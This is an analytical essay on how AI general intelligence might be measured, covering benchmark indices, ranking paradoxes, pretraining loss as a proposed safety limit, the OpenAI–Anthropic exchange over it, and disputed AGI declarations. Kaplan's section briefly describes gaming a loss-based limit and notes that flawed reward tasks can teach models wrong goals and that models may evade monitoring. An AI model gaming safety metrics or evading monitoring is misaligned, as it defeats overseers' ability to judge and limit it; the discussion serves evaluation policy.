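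Some of the apparent specialisation of models is therefore probably due to differences in how much they had practised for each test. This is good evidence that retraining makes rankings more consistent, but it doesn't show that the rankings become more correct, because benchmarks could agree with each other and still miss an ability that none of them tests. Customers also use models as they are sold, and may care little about how well a model could do after more training. Outsiders usually can't retrain the strongest commercial models as they wish, so they couldn't easily use this method to compare Astra and Fable.

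### Diverse tests or a stable ranking

Benchmarks that always agreed would produce a very stable ranking, but most of them would be redundant. In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (2024), Zhang and Moritz Hardt study this problem by treating benchmarks as voters and models as candidates. Kenneth Arrow showed in 1951 that every method of combining individual rankings of three or more candidates violates at least one of a few reasonable conditions. One of these is that the order of two candidates should not depend on a third.

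An average of ranks violates this condition. Suppose model A beats model B on three tests and loses on two. A's average rank is 1.4 and B's is 1.6, so A leads. Then a weaker model C is added, which comes last on the three tests that A wins and between B and A on the other two. A's average rank rises to 1.8 while B's stays at 1.6, so B now leads, although neither model's results have changed.

| Model | Ranks on five tests before C | Average | Ranks on five tests with C | Average |
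|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 | 1.4 | 1, 1, 1, 3, 3 | 1.8 |
| B | 2, 2, 2, 1, 1 | 1.6 | 2, 2, 2, 1, 1 | 1.6 |
| C | – | – | 3, 3, 3, 2, 2 | 2.6 |

B now leads, even though C scores below B on every test and neither A nor B has changed. If A had scored above B on all five tests, adding another model could not have reversed their order.

Averaging scores instead of ranks avoids this problem, but the ranking then depends on how each test is scaled. Zhang and Hardt examined both methods on existing collections of tests. They defined diversity as how much the tests' rankings disagreed, and sensitivity as how much the overall ranking changed after alterations that should be irrelevant, such as adding a weak model. More diverse collections had more sensitive overall rankings.

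A stable ranking therefore doesn't necessarily mean that an index is good, because the index's tests may all measure much the same thing. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* makes a similar point about its own 75% factor. An index of general intelligence should include diverse tests, and its users will then have to accept that the order of closely matched models can depend on small decisions.

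### A profile of abilities instead

Another way to avoid choosing weights is to report several abilities separately. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), Lexin Zhou and colleagues rate each task's demands with 18 written rubrics, which cover abilities such as quantitative reasoning, attention and understanding other people's minds, as well as several fields of knowledge. In a later application, *Scales++* (2025), a language model reads each task and rates it from 0 to 5 on each scale the paper uses.

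A model's level on each scale is estimated by comparing these demands with its successes and failures, and is roughly the demand at which its success rate drops to half. Suppose a negotiation task requires level 2 in quantitative reasoning and level 3 in understanding other people. A model with levels of 5 and 2, respectively, will probably fail, and one with levels of 3 and 4 will probably succeed, although both average 3.5.

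The difficulty of a benchmark in Epoch's index depends on how the tested models did on it, whereas a demand level depends only on the task and the rubric, so adding more models or people doesn't change it. Zhou and colleagues report that demand levels predict well whether a model will succeed at a new task, including tasks from benchmarks they had not used before. That would be useful for assessing a claim about AGI, because someone could rate the demands of ordinary jobs and check which ones a system can meet.

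The main weakness is that the ratings depend on the rubrics and on the language model that applies them. If that model rates a type of task as easy because it is easy for language models, all the profiles will contain the same error. Profiles also rank two models only when one matches or beats the other on every ability, so choosing a single winner between Astra and Fable could still require deciding how much weight to give each ability.

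### Whether equal steps are equal gains

An index can rank models correctly without showing how far apart they are. The distances matter when someone uses an index to measure the speed of progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) did this with AECI, Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index. It estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's conclusion that Anthropic had made "roughly two years of historical progress over the last year".

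The result depends on which models and which method the analyst uses. According to Mowshowitz, adding unreleased models, which outsiders cannot test, raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

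Even a perfectly measured ratio between two rates of progress would depend on the scale. Suppose the ability score of a developer's best model rises from 135 to 150 in one year and to 178.5 in the next, so the second gain is 1.9 times the first. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, the model's score rises from 18% to 50% and then to 95%, so the second gain is only 1.4 times the first. On a benchmark with the same slope and a difficulty of 190, the score rises from 0.4% to 1.8% and then to 24%, so the second gain is 16 times the first.

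An index is better than either benchmark for this purpose because its scale doesn't compress gains at either end. Each 10-point step multiplies the odds of success by the same factor, about 2.7 if the slope is 0.1. But nobody has shown that each step represents the same gain in intelligence. Stretching the upper part of the scale would keep the models in the same order but change the ratio between the two years.

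Ho and colleagues found that ability on their scale closely tracked the logarithm of METR's time horizon, which gives one way to interpret the steps. Their formula gives a horizon of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 3 hours for GPT-5. An increase of 0.55 units, which was about a year's progress, multiplies the horizon by 7.6. That adds 25 minutes to the length of task a model can do if it starts from GPT-4's level, and 20 hours if it starts from GPT-5's. An employer who counts hours of work would therefore consider the second gain much larger, although both are the same multiple.

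The claim that progress has accelerated is safer than any exact ratio, because it holds on several scales. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence of acceleration since 2023 on three of the four measures it examined: Epoch's own index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and an index of mathematics benchmarks.

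## Prediction loss of the base model

Epoch's index and similar scores need new benchmarks whenever models become too capable for the old ones. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI proposed an alternative that requires no tasks or grading. It measures how well the base model predicts text. The base model is the model after pretraining, the first stage of training, and before later training teaches it to follow instructions, reason at length and use tools.

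### How a prediction becomes a score

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to every token that could come next. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" to explain how these predictions are scored. The tester shows the model "I really like" and looks up the probability it gave to "chocolate". The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, so it is zero when the probability is 1 and grows as the probability falls. The average penalty over a whole test text is called the log-perplexity or cross-entropy loss, and a lower value means better prediction.

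Suppose two models gave these probabilities to the three tokens in a text. A nat is the unit that natural logarithms produce, and equals about 1.44 bits.

| | First token | Second token | Third token | Average loss | Total in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1.39 nats | 6 |
| Model Y | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0.92 nats | 4 |

The last column is also the size of the compressed text, so a model that predicts the text better also compresses it better. Arithmetic coding, a compression method, starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among all possible next tokens in proportion to the probabilities the model assigns them. It keeps the part that belongs to the actual token, divides that part in the same way for the following token, and so on. With model X, the three tokens leave an interval 1/64 wide (1/2 × 1/4 × 1/8), and it takes about 6 bits to pick out one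 of 64 equal parts. With model Y, the interval is 1/16 wide and 4 bits are enough. Anyone who has the same model can reverse the steps and recover the text exactly.

### From compression to intelligence

A compressor saves space by exploiting regularities. The more of a text's regularities come from arithmetic, physics or human motives, the more knowledge of these subjects a model needs to compress it well. For example, to predict what follows "17 × 24 =", a model has to retrieve a stored answer or calculate it. Legg and Hutter's definition of universal intelligence relies on a similar preference for short descriptions.

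The obvious objection is that a zip program compresses text without understanding any of it. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026), a philosophy paper, replies that all compression reflects sensitivity to some kind of structure, but that compression alone doesn't determine what the compressor understands. For example, a zip program detects repeated strings. Shorthand shortens an astronomer's notes without helping anyone predict where a planet will be next.

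An average loss does not show this difference, because it can fall by the same amount for two improvements that few people would call equal gains in intelligence. For example, a text might have 99 routine tokens and one that requires real insight. If a model raises its probability for the hard token from 1% to 50%, its average loss falls by 0.039 nats. If it instead raises its probability for each routine token from 95% to 98.8%, its average loss also falls by 0.039 nats.

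*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known early experiment on whether loss tracks ability in practice, and it tested 31 public models from many organisations. It measured compression by the models' loss on recent text that they were unlikely to have seen in training: 131 million characters of web pages, 98 million of computer code and 101 million of mathematics papers. It measured intelligence by the models' average scores on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematics. In each of the three areas, the correlation between loss and benchmark score was about −0.95, so loss accounted for about 90% of the variation in scores.

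This is strong evidence that loss can replace a set of benchmarks for base models that differ widely in ability. It can't show that loss is a better measure than benchmarks, because Huang and colleagues used benchmark scores as their stand-in for intelligence. Their models ranged from 1.3 billion to 72 billion parameters, and the correlation, like the general factor, may be much weaker among the leading models alone. *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) questions whether the relationship holds for code, which follows strict formal rules that ordinary language lacks.

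Huang and colleagues tested only base models. One reason they gave was the common belief that a model acquires its intelligence in pretraining and that later training hardly changes it. This belief was reasonable in April 2024 but became much harder to defend once companies began training models to reason at length.

### What OpenAI published

Companies usually keep their models' losses secret, but *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives the losses of the company's models from GPT-3.5 onwards. The test text is a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, which the company kept out of training. The table adds the typical probability that each loss implies for the correct next token (the geometric mean, e^(−loss)).

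| Log-perplexity | Model | Typical probability | Ability that Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | GPT-4 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| About 0.76 | A later model he doesn't name | 47% | Solutions to open mathematics problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | None yet | About 50% | Unknown, but he expects it to be transformative |

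Pachocki describes AI development as building a compressor and then using techniques to bring out abilities it already has. He expects loss to stay informative longer than benchmarks, because the tests that suited GPT-2 and GPT-3 were largely saturated by the time of GPT-4. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for more than a year, and his most striking evidence is that they began to produce important results once the company switched to the model with a loss of about 0.76.

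Pachocki proposes loss as "a shared benchmark for general intelligence" and as a basis for common limits, under which companies would agree not to go below a certain loss until they had reached a specified milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he didn't set a first limit or a date.

Matching losses to abilities is weaker evidence than it looks, because the models all come from one company and are in roughly chronological order. Almost anything that improved over time, including the size of the company's computers, would also line up with the new abilities. The model at 0.76 may also have had better training after pretraining, so its lower loss may not explain all of its success. Pachocki concedes that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. A prediction made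 in advance would be a better test, but "further transformative capabilities" at 0.68 to 0.70 is too vague for anyone to refute.

Loss does have an advantage over training compute, which regulators and forecasters often use to judge how advanced a model is. A better design or better data lowers a model's loss even if compute stays the same, so loss reflects improvements in efficiency that compute misses. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the state of the art.

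### The sudden fall in 2026

Two days after OpenAI's post, METR published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis of the 13 models in the series. In its fit of two straight lines to the losses, log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. The fit excludes an unreleased internal model. The paper also discusses what further data would help to interpret the change.

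A fall from 0.76 to 0.69, in the middle of the range where Pachocki expects new abilities, would take about three years at the old rate and five to six months at the new one.

The losses fell less steadily than the earlier line suggests. The drop of 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 equals more than three and a half years of progress at 0.022 a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses although they are almost three years apart. OpenAI's pretraining loss therefore seems to have dropped sharply, stayed nearly flat for a long time except in the larger GPT-4.5, and then fallen steeply.

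In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the forum user gw explains the descent by arguing that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, solved its problems around March 2026, and then benefited from two years of accumulated research and computing power all at once. gw presents this as the default explanation, not as an established fact. Pachocki similarly attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and computing, and to a lesser extent to automation. If they are right, some of the speed came from catching up, so extending the steep line far into the future would be risky.

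Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written about trends in AI, worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, partly because OpenAI has said that it had little held-out data. OpenAI also changed its tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the graph may not correct for this.

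Such an error would distort the plateau more than the descent. If the new tokeniser's tokens were 5% longer on average, a model that predicted the text exactly as well as before would make fewer but harder predictions, and its loss per token would rise from 0.91 to about 0.96. A measured loss of 0.90 for GPT-4o would then hide real progress. But a single change of tokeniser before 2026 couldn't cause a fall in loss during 2026.

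A change in training data could explain the sudden fall in loss. Raschka suggests that some of the gains from pretraining may come from deciding how much code to include. If OpenAI trained its 2026 models on a larger share of code, their loss on code would fall even if they became no better at predicting anything else. Pachocki left GPT-2 and GPT-3 out of the series for a related reason, which is that performance on code is a poor measure of the general ability of models trained on other text. Publishing the same 13 models' losses on ordinary prose would show whether the sudden fall is specific to code.

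### Comparing models from two companies

The tokeniser problem is worse between companies, because each company has its own tokeniser. Suppose that on the same text, company A's model has a loss of 0.80 nats per token and company B's has 0.84, but A's tokens average 4 bytes and B's average 4.5. (A byte is one character of plain English or code.) B's model then has the lower loss per byte, at about 0.187 nats compared with 0.200 for A's.

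| | Loss per token | Bytes per token | Loss per byte | Bits per byte | Size of a compressed 1,000,000-byte file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.80 nats | 4.0 | 0.200 nats | 0.29 | 36,100 bytes |
| Model B | 0.84 nats | 4.5 | 0.187 nats | 0.27 | 33,700 bytes |

Bits per byte is the loss per token divided by the number of bytes per token and then by 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2. B would fall behind A only if its loss rose above 0.90 per token. Huang and colleagues used bits per character for the same reason. They also gave every model the same amount of preceding text, 1,900 tokens, because models predict better with more of it.

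The conversion works only if both models predict the same text, and each company currently uses its own, so outsiders cannot place Anthropic's Claude models on OpenAI's scale. Anthropic has released its own curve, but *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that only the shapes of the two curves can be compared, not their heights.

Agreeing to use OpenAI's test text wouldn't solve this. A company's code is full of internal names, private libraries and local coding conventions. A model that had seen related code in training would predict these details more accurately than an equally intelligent model that hadn't. OpenAI kept the test sample out of training, but a company can hardly remove everything that resembles its own code from its training data.

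Differences in training data may matter more than differences in model design. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with every combination of methods and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over that period, and better methods 3.7 times. They thought it obvious that loss on one fixed text couldn't rank models trained on different datasets, so they compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. It is uncertain whether the same holds at the scale of commercial models. If it does, loss on a single text is least reliable for comparing models from companies with different data, which is the comparison that interests people most.

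### Ability that the loss doesn't register

Anthropic replied to OpenAI on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, praises Pachocki for sharing the data and calls loss "an excellent research tool", for instance for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he thinks loss alone is a poor basis for a limit. His main evidence combines OpenAI's published losses with scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch's index. Another Chinese report, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, gives the figures.

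| Model | Log-perplexity | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have practically the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher, a larger gap than the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 on Epoch's own scale. The difference comes from later training, which rewards a model for solving problems. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show the same pattern, with nearly identical losses but scores of 130, 133 and 140. A limit at a loss of 0.90 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher.

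Pachocki had listed this weakness himself. He wrote that reasoning step by step drastically increases a model's abilities but doesn't lower its loss. He answers that pretraining creates the abilities and later training brings them out, so loss measures what a model could do rather than what it does. One comparison in the table supports him. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 both lack the long reasoning of o1 and o3, and GPT-4.5, which has the lower loss, scores 10 points higher. A proper test would be to give the same later training to several base models with different losses and see whether those with lower losses scored higher.

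Even if a base model's prediction loss measures its intelligence, people who compare the intelligence of models usually mean the finished models. By loss alone, GPT-5.2 would be roughly equal to GPT-4, but even GPT-5, which came before GPT-5.2, has a METR time horizon about 45 times as long as GPT-4's.

Kaplan's second objection is that companies can manipulate the loss. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), he argues that a developer could avoid a limit, giving up almost nothing, by adjusting training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as strong. For example, it could leave out text that resembles the test. A company that wanted to top a ranking would instead add as much of that text as it could. He also fears that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more training with rewards, where flawed tasks can teach a model to pursue the wrong goals.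 He would track loss together with the finished model's abilities, its capacity to evade monitoring and its contribution to AI research.

Other developers have said less. According to PYMNTS, Google DeepMind researchers pointed out that a low score doesn't prove accuracy, and Microsoft's AI chief said companies' scores aren't directly comparable. The score measures how well a model predicts the test text, even where the text is false. If the text repeats a popular misconception, a model that predicts the truth instead gets a worse score.

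### Why no loss marks AGI

Even a perfect predictor could not foresee everything in a text, such as a randomly generated password or a programmer's choice between two equally good names. The loss therefore has a floor above zero, and Pachocki says that nobody knows where it is for OpenAI's code. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 removed almost half of the avoidable loss if the floor is 0.60, but only about a quarter if it is 0.30.

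Pachocki expects apparent progress to slow near the floor, while smaller reductions in loss bring larger gains in intelligence. If so, a flat loss curve could mean either that pretraining had stalled or that models were close to perfect prediction, and equal reductions in loss wouldn't bring equal gains in ability. The Effective Altruism Forum post *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* compares loss to reaction time, which is related to human intelligence, but not linearly.

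A human baseline wouldn't provide a threshold either. One could measure programmers' loss by asking them to guess the next token of OpenAI's code. But people don't use their intelligence to guess tokens, and someone who can't predict how a colleague will name a variable may still write a better program. A model could predict tokens better than every programmer and still be unable to finish a week's work. So a threshold for AGI would have to come from another test, and that test would decide whether a model had reached it.

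### A test text held by a third party

Many of these problems arise because each company chooses and holds its own test text. An independent organisation could collect new, unpublished writing in several languages and fields, along with code from many companies, and keep it private so that nobody could train on it in advance. It could measure every base model's loss in bits per byte, giving each model the same amount of preceding text. With enough test text, chance would hardly affect the results.

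This would show which base model predicts each kind of text best, without any correction for tokenisers. If the organisation could also run OpenAI's older models, the results would show whether the 2026 fall in loss also appears on text other than OpenAI's code, which would largely answer Ord's worry. If one model predicted every kind of text best, that would be strong evidence that it is the best base model. If one model led on code and another on prose, somebody would again have to decide how much weight to give each kind of text.

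The organisation would need to see the probabilities a base model gives to each token. Outsiders rarely have that access, because companies mostly sell finished models. The organisation can't simply test finished models instead because, as Huang and colleagues explain, later training turns a general predictor of text into one suited to questions and answers. Pachocki notes that newer methods can blur the boundary between the stages of training. If companies mix the stages, they will also have to agree which version of a model counts as the base model before anyone can measure it.

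## Expert verdicts, public declarations and contracts

No measure, including prediction loss, can show that AGI has arrived until somebody decides what counts as AGI. Four researchers at the University of California San Diego made that decision in a comment published in *Nature* in February 2026, "Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear". Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, who work in philosophy, computer science, linguistics and data science, argued that current language models already have general intelligence.

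### The case that AGI already exists

Chen and his co-authors start from a common informal definition of general intelligence, under which a system can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". The definition is quoted in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. They look for breadth (ability in many fields) and depth (strong performance within each). They don't require perfection or mastery of every subject, because no person has either, and they don't require a system to think the way people do.

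They also don't rely on any single test. Johnson, who wrote about the comment for their university, describes three levels of increasingly demanding evidence.

| Level | Examples of evidence | Whether current models meet it, according to Chen and his co-authors |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Basic literacy, adequate conversation | Yes |
| Expert | Gold-medal results at olympiads, PhD-level problems in several fields, competent creative and practical reasoning | Yes |
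| Superhuman | Revolutionary scientific breakthroughs | They don't claim this |

They don't require machines to reach the third level, since few people do. Their central argument is that fairness requires judging machines by the standard we apply to people. We infer that other people understand something from what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and we accept much weaker evidence from them than language models have already provided.

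The argument is weak where it assumes that the same evidence supports the same conclusion about a person and a machine. Nobody needs to test whether a teenager who wins a medal at a mathematics olympiad can remember yesterday's conversation, because practically everyone who can win one can also do that. GPT-5 was very good at mathematics but scored zero for storing new memories. A medal is therefore weaker evidence of a machine's other abilities than of a person's, so a fair examiner would have to test more of the machine's abilities directly.

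Chen and his co-authors also answer a series of objections. Several philosophers who commented on Daily Nous found the answers too quick.

| Objection | Answer in *Nature* | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Models have no goals of their own | An oracle that gave accurate answers only when asked would still be intelligent | Will Conner: general intelligence plausibly requires forming new goals in new situations |
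| Models have no body | People would call a disembodied alien on the radio intelligent, and Stephen Hawking's disability did not reduce his intelligence | Conner: the point of a body is to get feedback from the environment, and Hawking had one |
| Models invent facts | People also have false memories and state them confidently | Elisa Freschi: models make completely different kinds of mistakes |
| Models need far more data than children | A chess master who needed ten years plays as well as one who needed a single year | Freschi: so large a gap suggests that children recognise patterns in a way that models don't |
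| Models have no inner picture of the world | Having one only requires the ability to say what would happen if circumstances were different | Ali Hasan: this ignores John Searle's argument that a program could answer correctly without understanding |

Chollet distinguishes skill from general intelligence, so the answer about chess is less convincing for general intelligence than for skill. The masters are equally good at chess, but calling someone generally intelligent is partly a claim about how they would do at games they haven't played yet.

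Daniel Story noticed that the comment's standard shifts. Chen and his co-authors define general intelligence by what humans can do, but then call it an anthropocentric bias to include human abilities that involve movement. They could fix this by leaving out physical tasks from the start, as Hendrycks and colleagues do. Conner found a similar shift in their alien example, which shows that a being without a body can be intelligent but not that it can do almost everything people can. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that the comment slips from "general intelligence" to "AGI".

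### Whether it matters how a machine works

Other critics reject the inference from behaviour altogether. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, also writing on Daily Nous, begins with a version of Block's lookup table and adds an argument about evidence. A shopper can usually recognise fruit at a glance, but a glance is no longer enough once she learns that many people have been making imitation fruit. Similarly, Maudlin argues, knowing that engineers built a system to produce humanlike text should change what we infer from its text.

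Maudlin is right that this knowledge is relevant, but the shopper can still cut the fruit open or taste it. Testing a system on long, unfamiliar tasks, which it could hardly complete by imitation alone, serves a similar purpose. Maudlin doesn't accept this, because he thinks no output could be enough by itself. On that view, most tests designed to detect AGI are useless.

In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argued that people and language models are not comparable black boxes. We have no rival explanation for intelligent behaviour in people, because we don't fully know how human minds work. But language models are known to work by statistically optimised prediction of tokens, which he considers enough to explain their behaviour. In his view, to establish AGI, someone would have to show behaviour that token prediction cannot explain.

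No system that engineers understood could meet this condition, however capable it was. The explanation "it predicts tokens" is also too general to explain why one model proves a theorem and another fails to, because it applies equally to both. Johnson quotes Bergen saying that researchers don't understand why they succeeded in building such capable systems.

The most detailed reply is *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, in which Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus expand their letter to *Nature*. It cites an experiment in which people and language models judged the reliability of news sources. They often reached the same verdicts, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgement and the models gave confident answers. This is good evidence against treating equal scores as equal ability. Because the experiment measured behaviour, somebody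 who judges intelligence only by behaviour can accept the result and add a test of how confident a model is when the evidence is weak.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also argue that AGI originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and that Chen and his co-authors have weakened the term. They cite Legg and Hutter as a precedent. Legg and Hutter's formula does cover a huge range of environments, but it adds up only rewards, so it can't support the claim that a system's inner workings matter. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also described AI's mathematical successes as mostly rapid recombination of known techniques, which was easier to say of the isolated problems solved by early 2026 than of the Riemann hypothesis. Their complaints about reliability and dependence on human guidance don't rest on mathematics, and the November proof doesn't resolve them.

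### The declarations of September 2026

The September declarations came with much less argument. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* quotes Brockman as saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there." According to the company blog StudioMeyer, when reporters asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term no longer triggered any contract terms and had become "a mission concept or spiritual concept".

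Brockman was even vaguer in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. He said the model that crosses "most people's AGI threshold" might be the previous one, Astra or the next one. A survey could test this prediction about opinion, but the prediction doesn't help determine which threshold is right.

Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X on 6 September that AGI had arrived, and congratulated OpenAI on Astra. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) notes that he gave no definition. In March he had told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI already existed. According to R&D World, he defined it then as an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He added that the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia were zero.

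A single success of this kind would be weak evidence. Suppose 100,000 agents each launch an app, and each has a 1 in 20,000 chance of reaching a billion dollars. The probability that at least one succeeds is above 99%, although nearly all of them fail. Most people couldn't found such a company either, so a system that fails the test could still match ordinary human ability. The analyst Gil Luria said the idea remains hypothetical until somebody sees a billion-dollar business built by an agent, or by one person with a model (Roytburg, 2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*).

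Huang gains if people believe him. According to The Next Web, Nvidia invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February and sold the chips that trained Astra. Huang was replying to the head of Crusoe, the company that built OpenAI's data centre in Texas, who had called the site "the birthplace of AGI". Brockman's company also benefits, though he hedged more. These interests are a good reason to ask for a test that someone else can run, though they don't make the claim false.

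### Which tests Astra has taken

The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI*, published on 10 September 2026, compares Astra's results with tests that researchers have proposed since 1950, including the imitation game, Nilsson's employment test, tests in which a robot makes coffee or attends university, and newer benchmarks. Astra had direct results on ARC-AGI-3 and on benchmarks of mathematics, coding, office work and computer use, but none on several other proposed dimensions of intelligence.

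For both the imitation game and the Lovelace test, the table lists only evidence from earlier GPT models. A machine passes the Lovelace test by creating something that its designers cannot explain. This gives language models an odd advantage, because their developers can rarely explain a particular output in detail.

The AGI Society warns against crediting Astra with what other systems have done. Days after the launch, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had produced the solution, and Astra had only helped to formalise and check it. Suppose a definition of AGI requires eight of ten abilities. If one model has five and another has the other five, neither is AGI, even though together they have all ten. A company could put both behind one interface and submit them as a single system, but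 it would then have to test that system, including whether it sends each task to the right model.

The warning also applies to the society's own table. Earlier models have succeeded in the imitation game, so Astra could probably pass too. But GPT-4.5 did far worse without a suitable prompt, and a newer model might have a more recognisable style.

### Ten tasks and a threshold of eight

Marcus answered Huang with a list of ten very different tasks that he had drawn up with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who left OpenAI in 2024. The two men agreed that success on at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. Many educated adults can do some of the tasks, such as following a new film and laughing at the right moments, or learning a new video game within hours. Others need a professional, such as writing a sound legal brief without invented cases. Three require work good enough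 to win an Oscar, a Pulitzer or a Nobel prize.

The prize-level tasks make this a strange test of human-level ability. A system that did the other seven tasks perfectly would still need at least one achievement that almost no human could match to reach eight points. Roytburg presents the list as a way to make the standard of a "well-educated adult" concrete, but very few well-educated adults can write an Oscar-worthy screenplay. Reaching eight points would be impressive evidence for AGI, but falling one point short would be poor evidence against it.

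*Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived Following OpenAI's Astra Release*, a short news summary, reports that Marcus thought Astra met one or two of the ten, but doesn't list which. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are relevant to the video-game task, and its work on the Navier–Stokes proof is relevant to the task of turning ordinary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. But the list requires success with almost any game and with arbitrary proofs, so a high score on one collection of games or one formalised proof isn't enough.

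### A definition worth billions

For several years, a decision about AGI would have had legal consequences. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI planned to license only its "pre-AGI technologies", so Microsoft would have no rights to later ones. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the arrangement from then on. OpenAI's charter was too vague to settle a dispute over whether AGI had been reached. In 2024 the news site The Information reported that, under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would have reached AGI when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

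Profit is easier to check than intelligence, but it is a poor measure of it. A company with a modest model could make $100 billion if it had many advertisers, and strong competitors could keep a company with a much better model from doing so. The wording also referred to the ability to generate the profits, so before the money came in, somebody would still have had to judge whether OpenAI had that ability.

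In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (Microsoft, 2025). A declaration would now have less effect, because Microsoft's rights to models and products ran until 2032 and included models made after AGI. But its rights to OpenAI's research methods would end when the panel confirmed AGI or in 2030, whichever came first, so OpenAI still had a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft had a reason to dispute it.

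The panel never had to rule on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. On 27 April 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI (2026) published a new agreement. Microsoft's licence still runs until 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison reads those words as the end of the AGI clause. Four months later, Brockman said that OpenAI had reached AGI, and no panel had to examine his claim.

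### Forecasters, researchers and bond markets

Forecasting sites also need a rule that settles the matter, because they have to score their users. Metaculus has a long-running question about the first general AI system, and it sets four conditions that a single system must meet:

- pass a two-hour Turing test with judges who are trying to expose it
- assemble a complicated model car from instructions
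- score at least 75% in every subject, and 90% on average, on a broad set of exam questions
- solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt

Such exams and programming problems are no longer hard for strong models, so the answer depends mainly on the other two conditions. A system could do all mental work better than people and still fail these conditions because it lacked good enough robotic hands, or because nobody had organised the Turing test.

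Researchers' answers to surveys depend heavily on how the question is worded. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* cites expert forecasts from 2023 with a median date of 2047 for unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The experts gave a 10% chance of this by 2027. They gave the full automation of labour a 50% chance only by 2116, even though a machine that could do every task could also do the tasks in every job. Some of the 69-year gap may reflect the time needed to adopt the technology, but much of it probably comes from how people respond to the two descriptions. The forecasts predate the recent results, and they concern when such machines will arrive rather than whether AGI exists now.

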